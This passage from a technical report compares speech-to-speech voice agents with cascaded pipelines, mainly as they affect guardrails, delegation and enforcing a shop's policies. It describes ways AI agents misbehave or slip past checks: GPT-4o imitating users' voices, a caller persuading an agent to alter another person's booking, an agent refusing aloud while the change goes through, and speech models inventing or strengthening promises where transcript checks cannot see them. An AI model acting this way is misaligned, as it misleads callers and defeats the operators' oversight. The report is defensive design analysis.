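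1. **Buffer.** The application stores the model's audio and keeps receiving the transcript. It has to divide the speech into segments itself, because GPT-Live provides no signal for where one ends.
2. **Decide.** It waits for the text that belongs to a segment, then runs the check.
3. **Release or discard.** If the segment passes, the caller hears the original audio. If it fails, or the transcript doesn't arrive, or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio and uses a fallback that the developer has chosen, such as "Let me put you through to a colleague."
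4. **Recover.** If the caller interrupts, the application clears all the audio that belongs to the interrupted speech. It also ignores any approval that arrives afterwards, which could otherwise play a sentence the caller had already cut off.

Matching the text to the audio takes care because GPT-Live's main WebSocket connection supplies no audio timestamps. The audio copies that a sideband receives have timestamps, but the transcript's times are approximate. If the application cuts a segment in the wrong place, it could approve one phrase and play part of the next.

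The extra delay is 0.8 seconds only if the application checks each fragment as it arrives and plays everything 0.8 seconds late. This would work for a list of banned words, but checking a rule about promises usually requires the whole sentence. If the model produces speech no faster than it plays, the application has to wait at least as long as the sentence takes to play.

Suppose the agent says, "Yes, you can return it," which takes two seconds, and then a fifteen-word sentence about the conditions, which takes six. The first sentence is complete after 2 seconds and approved after 2.8, and the caller hears it until 4.8. The second is complete after 8 seconds and approved after 8.8. The caller waits almost three seconds for the first sentence, then hears four seconds of silence before the second. If the model generated speech ten times faster than it played, the first sentence would be approved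 after one second, and the second would be approved while the first was still playing.

Finding the end of the sentence takes time too. LiveKit's software divides GPT-Live's audio into turns by its loudness, and doesn't split a turn at a pause shorter than about half a second. An application that used the same rule would add that half second to the wait. The agent may also pause partway through its answer, so the check could still approve an offer of free returns before the agent adds a false time limit.

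The delay from a buffer also disrupts full-duplex conversation. GPT-Live listens while it speaks and relates the caller's reactions to what it is saying at that moment. If she hears everything 0.8 seconds late, her "no" may reach the model two words into its next sentence and seem to answer that sentence instead. An "mm-hmm" that the model timed for her pause would reach her after she had started talking again. OpenAI doesn't report how much a buffer harms GPT-Live's conversations, so a shop that wants one would have to measure the effect itself.

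### After the application discards a sentence

Speech that the application discards stays in GPT-Live's context. If the agent says, "I've refunded the delivery charge," and the application replaces this with "Let me check that for you," the model's context no longer matches what the caller heard. When the caller says, "Great, thanks," meaning that she'll wait, the model may respond as if she were thanking it for the refund and say goodbye.

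The shop can reduce the confusion by sending a note through session.thinking.append, such as "The caller did not hear your last sentence. No refund has been made." If the application played a fallback, the note should also include its words. As with the notes about recorded clips, the model may not use this information properly. OpenAI advises developers to test how the conversation continues after withheld audio or a fallback.

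The check will sometimes flag harmless speech as well. In the earlier example, the model makes a forbidden promise in one reply out of 200, and the check catches 95% of those promises. Suppose the check also wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In 20,000 replies, it would catch 95 forbidden promises and flag 199 harmless replies, so about two out of three interventions would be mistakes. If a shop takes 2,000 calls a day and each call has ten replies, about 190 calls a day, or nearly 10%, would include at least one false alarm.

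The shop can make false alarms less disruptive by matching its response to the possible harm. If a refund may be unauthorised, the shop can justify blocking it until a second check finishes, which the caller may not even notice, but cutting the agent off isn't always justified. Stopping the agent from reading out another customer's address is worth a few needless interruptions. A buffer makes this harder because every slow check either lengthens the silence or causes a reply to be discarded.

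### What OpenAI checks itself

While testing GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model, OpenAI found that it occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. A transcript guardrail would have missed this, because the words themselves could be acceptable. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists "unauthorized voice generation" first among the risks it covers. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the output audio and stops it if the voice isn't the approved one.

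A guardrail that checks only the transcript can also miss ordinary sounds. According to LiveKit, GPT-Live's audio can include laughter, which the model doesn't transcribe. If the agent laughed when a caller said her parcel was late for a funeral, the guardrail would have nothing to flag.

For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation. When its system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. Some of these checks face the same segmentation problem as developers do. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate user and assistant messages, so a server has to divide the continuous speech into messages. The latest message stays provisional, and its text,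 timing and even its speaker can change as more audio arrives. Finalising it early fragments the record, but waiting delays everything that depends on it.

The GPT-Live system card of July 2026 reports two tests of the models' replies. One uses recorded voice conversations that people had agreed to share. The other uses prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

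| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
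| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 improved in every category, most on gore. On real prompts, it improved most on illicit behaviour, but its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95 for the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. OpenAI says neither decline is statistically significant.

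These scores don't show how often GPT-Live gives an unsafe reply in normal use, because OpenAI made both tests difficult on purpose. It built the real-prompt test around cases that the Advanced Voice Mode models weren't yet handling ideally. This favours GPT-Live in the comparison, since a new model that was no safer overall would probably fail on different prompts. OpenAI also cautions that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which are often longer and more ambiguous and include users who persist after a refusal. The two scores for emotional reliance illustrate this. A shop that tests its own guardrail only on invented calls could be misled in the same way.

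The card's tables measure the models' replies. It gives no separate results for the live checks, such as how many words a user hears before an interruption or how often the checks interrupt harmless speech. The card describes the July launch in ChatGPT, two months before GPT-Live-1 reached the API, so the interventions it lists may not all protect developers' own calls. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, so the July scores may not apply to that model.

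OpenAI's checks enforce OpenAI's own policies, and OpenAI doesn't know a shop's refund limit. If the limit is 30 days and an agent promises a refund after six months, the agent has broken the shop's rule without saying anything sexual, violent or illegal.

### Forbidden words and required words

A guardrail can enforce a ban on certain wording if the application discards every segment of speech that it can't approve. When a transcript is missing or a check fails, the caller gets no answer, but the application still follows the rule. Discarding speech can't enforce required wording, such as "We record calls to train our staff," because removing a faulty version leaves the caller with no notice.

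A missing notice is also harder to detect than a forbidden word. GPT-Live sends transcript fragments only when there is text, so an agent that stays silent or skips the notice produces nothing for the check to flag. The software has to set a deadline, such as the start of the agent's first answer, and treat the notice as missing if the words haven't appeared by then.

The shop could hold the opening audio and release it only if the transcript matches the notice exactly. This would stop most paraphrases, though the sound can still differ from the transcript. If the words don't match, the software can prompt the model to try again, but that takes another three seconds plus the time for the check. The rejected notice will also still be in the model's context, so the model may continue as if the caller had heard it. The dependable fallback is a recorded clip, which a shop that has one ready could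 play from the start instead of generating the notice.

A guardrail can still help with a required notice by delaying later steps until the notice has played. For example, an application that sells Medicare plans could block benefit lookups until its playback log shows that the disclaimer has finished. The agent would then have no plan details to read out too early, but it could still guess an answer to "Does it cover dental?"

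## Splitting the work between a speaking model and a text model

A voice agent has less need to guess whether a Medicare plan covers dental care if it can ask a text model that has the plan's details. OpenAI calls this delegation. GPT-Live handles the conversation, passes reasoning and tool use to a backend, usually a text model, and tells the caller the result. GPT-Live calls no tools itself, according to the documentation of Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, so every lookup and booking happens outside the speaking model.

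Delegation restores part of the text stage, because the backend's answer exists as text before the caller hears it, as it would in a cascaded pipeline. GPT-Live uses that text as information and words the spoken answer itself, rather than having a synthesiser read the text aloud.

### A booking through GPT-Live

OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* follows an agent called Rowan, who books appointments for an invented company, Northstar Repairs. The developers write two prompts. The one for GPT-Live contains Rowan's greeting and manner, and tells the model to delegate when a caller wants an appointment, corrects a date or confirms a slot. The backend's prompt contains the booking procedure, and the backend has two tools, check_availability and book_appointment. A call might go like this:

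1. The caller asks, "Could someone come on Thursday afternoon?" GPT-Live delegates the request and perhaps says, "Let me have a look."
2. The backend reads the conversation as text and requests check_availability for Thursday.
3. Northstar's software runs the function and returns a record showing a free slot at 2 PM and no booking yet.
4. The backend writes that Thursday at 2 PM is available and that the caller has to confirm it. GPT-Live asks, "I've got Thursday at two. Shall I book that?"
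5. The caller agrees. GPT-Live delegates again, and the backend requests book_appointment.
6. Northstar's software checks that this caller may make the booking, and that the date, slot and confirmation still match the current request. Only then does it run the function.
7. The booking system reports success. The backend returns "Your appointment is confirmed for Thursday at 2:00 PM," and GPT-Live says, "You're all set for Thursday at two."

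The permission check is ordinary software, so it works regardless of how either model behaves. If a caller persuades GPT-Live to try to change somebody else's appointment, the software can block the change. OpenAI tells developers to test both the stored record and the spoken reply, because an agent can refuse aloud while the change goes through.

If the caller corrects the request by saying "Actually, Friday instead" during the Thursday lookup, Northstar's software gives the task a new revision number, clears any confirmation for Thursday and ignores results from the old request. This stops GPT-Live from announcing the wrong day, but it can't undo a Thursday booking that has already gone through. Interrupting the agent also doesn't stop the backend.

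Like the text model in a cascade, the backend also works from a transcript, including any errors in it, because delegation doesn't automatically send it the caller's audio. OpenAI suggests letting callers type details such as order numbers, which the application can pass to the backend unchanged.

Some decisions can't be made from words. For example, a company that leaves voicemail messages has to know when the recorded greeting has ended, which may depend on detecting a beep. OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call's audio to a separate Realtime session used only as a detector, and holding the agent's speech until the line is ready to record.

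### Who runs the backend

Developers choose between two modes of delegation when they create a session, and they have to start a new session to change modes.

| | Responses delegation | Client delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | A text model that OpenAI hosts and the developer selects | Any model, agent or service that the developer connects |
| What the backend knows about the call | Context that OpenAI's service supplies | Context that the developer's software assembles |
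| Where the backend's answer goes | Straight to GPT-Live | To the developer's software, which decides what to pass on |
| Who runs the developer's own functions and checks permissions | The developer's software | The developer's software |

Responses delegation is named after the OpenAI interface that runs the backend model. OpenAI recommends starting with it because OpenAI's service prepares the requests and returns the answers. The shop can still keep private data out of the conversation by limiting what its own functions return. For example, its order lookup could return a status and a date but not an address. But the shop can't check the backend's finished answer before GPT-Live receives it.

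With client delegation, the developer's software gets that chance, but it has to work out what the caller wants from the transcripts and its own records, because GPT-Live's notification contains an identifier and a time but not the request. The notification may also arrive before the transcript of the sentence is complete. OpenAI advises against matching keywords, because a "yes" can confirm a slot, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. Pipecat sends the backend everything both sides have said since the last delegation and leaves it to infer the task.

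The answer then returns to the developer's software. Pipecat lets developers add a function that receives each piece of the backend's output and can rewrite it or stop it from being spoken. If the shop's backend produced "The jacket shipped today and should arrive at 14 Mill Lane tomorrow," the function could remove the address, compare the date with the order record, or replace the whole sentence with a template. This function has the same role as f at a cascade's text checkpoint, except that its output goes to a model that will rephrase it.

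### What the check can't reach

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent might commit it to something its records don't support. There are three ways this can happen. The backend's result may be wrong when it reaches GPT-Live (R), GPT-Live's version may promise more than the result does (V), or GPT-Live may make a promise with no result behind it (O). So

P(unsupported commitment) ≤ P(R) + P(V) + P(O).

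Client delegation lets the shop reduce P(R). If its software fills a template from the order database, P(R) is about equal to the database's error rate. The other two terms depend on the speaking model. In a cascade that checks every complete reply, V would occur only if the synthesiser misread the text in a way that created a new promise, and O would occur only if it spoke without any text.

GPT-Live is especially likely to make an unsupported promise while the caller waits for a result, because it can keep talking while the backend works. OpenAI warns that holding back a result won't pause all speech. Suppose a lookup takes four seconds and the caller asks in the meantime, "It'll be here by Friday, won't it?" GPT-Live might answer, "Yeah, that should be fine," before the backend returns a delivery date of Monday. The shop can suppress the automatic "let me check", or delay it (by 800 milliseconds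 in one OpenAI example) so that its software has time to cancel it, but neither setting stops GPT-Live from answering a direct question.

GPT-Live may also answer without delegating. Its prompt lists the subjects to hand over, but the model may not follow that list, as with any other instruction. Northstar's prompt lets the model handle greetings, brief clarifications and repeats of a result that is still current. The question "What if I'm out when he comes?" isn't on either list. If GPT-Live answers it directly with "He'll wait fifteen minutes," Northstar's software has no backend text to check.

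A rule that appears only in the backend's prompt has no effect on such answers. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put safety and privacy limits in both prompts wherever they affect what each model may say or do. Including the shop's returns policy in GPT-Live's prompt makes the model less likely to contradict it, but the model can then answer questions about returns without delegating, in its own words and from a copy that may be out of date.

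When the backend fails, GPT-Live has to explain the failure to the user. By default, Pipecat abandons a client delegation after two minutes and tells GPT-Live that the work couldn't be completed. Northstar's prompts instruct both models to describe a booking as unconfirmed if its outcome is unclear. They also instruct the backend not to retry automatically, since the first attempt may have succeeded. Northstar's software can enforce the ban on retries, but GPT-Live could still tell the user that the booking went through.

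### From "should arrive" to "will arrive"

One of OpenAI's sample results for client delegation is "The order shipped today and should arrive tomorrow." The application sends it as commentary, which GPT-Live is meant to put in its own words. Suppose the caller hears, "Good news, it's shipped, and it will arrive tomorrow!" GPT-Live has turned the backend's estimate ("should arrive") into a promise. The order and the day are still right, so a test that looked only for the date would pass the reply.

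Suppose 500 callers a day ask the shop about deliveries, the carrier meets 92% of its estimates, and GPT-Live drops the "should" on 2% of these calls. Ten callers a day would then get a firm promise, and the carrier would break about four of those promises every five days. Most of those callers would only be annoyed, but one who had taken a day off work to wait for the parcel might ask for compensation. The shop might then argue, as Air Canada did, that it wasn't responsible for what its agent said. The 2% is invented, because none of OpenAI's launch results for GPT-Live-1 measures how often a paraphrase changes a commitment.

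Only one short word in that sentence expresses uncertainty, so GPT-Live could easily drop it. A prompt that asks for a warm, reassuring manner may make this more likely. The shop can instead send "Estimated delivery is tomorrow. The carrier does not guarantee this date." GPT-Live would then have to leave out both the word "estimated" and the whole second sentence to make the same mistake. This could still happen, but the shop can use test calls to count how often GPT-Live makes the mistake with each version.

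Paraphrase can also weaken a commitment. "Your appointment is confirmed for Thursday" could become "You should be booked in for Thursday," and a careful caller would ring back to check. The company would then have to handle another call, and might make a second booking if the next agent doesn't look at the record.

Client delegation does make these changes easier to detect. The shop has both the sentence it sent and a transcript of what GPT-Live said, whereas ServiceNow's researchers had no intended text to compare with the audio when they tested speech-to-speech models. A checking model only has to judge whether the spoken sentence promises more than the written one, which is a narrower task than judging whether it breaks any of the shop's policies. But unless the application holds back the audio, the caller has already heard the promise. The agent can correct itself ("Sorry, that's the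 carrier's estimate"), and the shop can text the caller the delivery estimate in wording that its own software controls.

### A cascade sold as speech-to-speech

ElevenLabs has taken the opposite approach and hidden the text stage. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) presents two "Speech to Speech models", launched on 20 October, that are "built on a cascaded architecture". ElevenLabs justifies the name on the grounds that the developer selects one model, sends it audio and gets audio back. In this report's terms, Eleven Realtime is a cascaded pipeline that ElevenLabs, rather than the developer, has assembled and tuned.

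Because every step in the pipeline produces text, a developer can see what the agent transcribed and what reply it generated, and so can tell a transcription error from a bad reply. ElevenAgents, ElevenLabs' platform for running voice agents, uses the same text to apply guardrails and remove personal data. Its transcripts show which message a guardrail blocked and why, according to the company's release notes.

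According to ElevenLabs' *Models*, the company manages the language model and the recognition and synthesis settings in Eleven Realtime, so the shop can't choose them itself. In an ordinary ElevenAgents cascade, developers can choose from more than 40 language models or connect their own. Connecting their own gives them the most control over wording, because their software supplies the text and can apply any check or template before sending it. With Eleven Realtime, the shop relies on ElevenLabs' guardrails.

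Developers can also connect in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the first. Eleven Realtime accepts code written for OpenAI's Realtime API, so a developer can switch by changing the address, the model name and a few settings. Kim notes that this route runs separately from ElevenAgents and lacks its platform features, so a shop that switches this way may not have the guardrails.

The text stage hasn't prevented every odd utterance. ElevenLabs has fixed a fault in which the "opener" of the larger model, Eleven Realtime v1 Max, could speak a tool call written out as text. In another fault, its agents read aloud internal labels that pointed to a procedure. A filter for that kind of string would be simple to write, but someone has to anticipate the problem.

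Eleven Realtime's speed weakens one of the usual arguments for speech-to-speech models. According to Kim, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that v1 Max answered 98.8% of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions correctly and took 0.57 seconds on average to start speaking, and no model on the leaderboard was both faster and more accurate. On a test of pauses, interruptions, turn-taking and backchannels, Max scored 94.1% and the smaller Mini 95.8%. ElevenLabs says these scores are in the same range as those of models without a text stage. None of these tests measures wording, but Max's speed, like Apple's ChipChat, suggests that a cascade needn't be slow.

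In *Cascaded vs Fused Models*, ElevenLabs, which has its own product to defend, argues that models which listen and speak at once have little capacity left for reasoning and tool use. This argument is weaker now that a speaking model can delegate those jobs to a text model, as GPT-Live-1's Tau3 result shows. ElevenLabs also calls guardrails on such models "very hard to enforce", and that objection still holds for spoken wording. A cascade can also recover some expression, since ElevenLabs' language model tells the synthesiser how to deliver a line, for example "reassuringly".

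### Several designs on one platform

Microsoft sells all of these designs together in its Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building and running AI agents, where voice agents became generally available on 18 November 2026. It offers GPT Live 1 alongside OpenAI's GPT Realtime models and Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, which is still in preview. GPT Live 1 can route tasks to agents that a company has already built in Foundry, which can look up facts and carry out the work while GPT Live 1 talks.

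The older Voice Live service, which Microsoft connected to Foundry agents earlier in 2026, offers a wider range of arrangements. Microsoft's *What is the Voice Live API?* lists text models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which form a cascade with Microsoft's recogniser and synthesiser. It also lists GPT-Realtime, which can produce its own speech or use one of Microsoft's synthetic voices, and phi4-mm-realtime, a small model that takes in audio and always uses a Microsoft voice, as in a half-cascade. Microsoft describes the whole service as speech-to-speech.

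A developer can change the kind of control available by changing the model's name in the settings. If the model is GPT-5, a synthesiser reads its text aloud. When GPT Live 1 is used with a Foundry agent behind it, the company controls the agent's facts and actions, but GPT Live 1 determines the wording.

Foundry's records help developers trace faults. After a slow answer about a bill, a developer can check the turn to see whether recognition, the model, a tool or synthesis caused the delay. The developer can also replay the call if the company has turned on transcript and audio capture. If someone disputes what the agent promised, that recording would be more useful than a prompt showing what the agent was supposed to say.

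Buyers can no longer tell from the label "speech-to-speech" whether a product has a text stage. They need to find out which component produces the final wording, and whether their own software can block a sentence before the caller hears it.

### How companies choose

OpenAI's customers mostly describe better conversations and less code. Stoyanov, whose company dropped 23,000 lines of code when it replaced a cascade with GPT-Live-1, also said the change had simplified its code by 80%. Alex Levy, Yelp's chief technology officer, said GPT-Live-1 had improved turn-taking and accuracy over the company's traditional voice architecture. Yelp's system answers restaurants' calls about reservations and food orders, and Levy said callers now speak in fuller sentences. OpenAI published these statements as part of the product's launch, and Levy gave no figures. The statements are still plausible, since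 GPT-Live handles pauses and interruptions itself.

OpenAI's advice is less one-sided than its customers' praise, since it recommends the chained pipeline "when each stage needs to be visible or replaceable". Its example is a company that stores the transcript, checks it against policy before the text agent replies, calls internal systems, and generates speech only after it has an approved answer.

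LiveKit calls the cascade "the right default" for most production agents. Its software supports cascades, turn-based speech models and GPT-Live, so it has less reason than OpenAI or ElevenLabs to favour one design. LiveKit says the cascade is better for scripted speech, live transcripts, auditing and mature tool calling, and recommends speech models to developers who care more about delay or expression than about detailed control. The points about scripts and auditing apply fully to GPT-Live, but the point about tool calling applies less because a text model calls GPT-Live's tools.

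Few accounts of switches come from outside the big vendors, and these also come from interested parties. Fora Soft, a firm that builds voice agents for clients, reports two migrations in opposite directions within a year. One client left Vapi, a hosted voice-agent service, for a system built on OpenAI's Realtime API and LiveKit to cut costs. A healthcare client went back to a chained pipeline because of a gap in compliance with HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Stoyanov's company also handles patients' calls but moved the other way, so a company's industry doesn't determine which design it chooses.

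Wrong wording did not prompt either of Fora Soft's clients to switch. Amazon chose a cascade for its role-playing employees more for a consistent persona and good reasoning than for exact sentences. A company may choose a design based on cost, privacy law and code maintenance before anyone measures how often the agent misquotes notices. Its engineers then have to find a way to deliver the notices within that design.

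Delegation makes that purchase easier to reverse. OpenAI tells companies with a chained pipeline to keep their text agent, tools and business rules, and to replace the speech recogniser and synthesiser with GPT-Live. A shop could run the same text agent behind GPT-Live and a chained pipeline, sending general enquiries to GPT-Live and calls about credit terms to the pipeline. It could also run the same test calls through both and compare the results.

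That comparison would have to cover the shop's checks as well as its conversations. If the old cascade checked each reply before the synthesiser spoke it, applying the same check only to the backend's answer would leave GPT-Live's own sentences unchecked. To keep the old protection, the shop would have to check GPT-Live's audio before playing it, which would add a delay.
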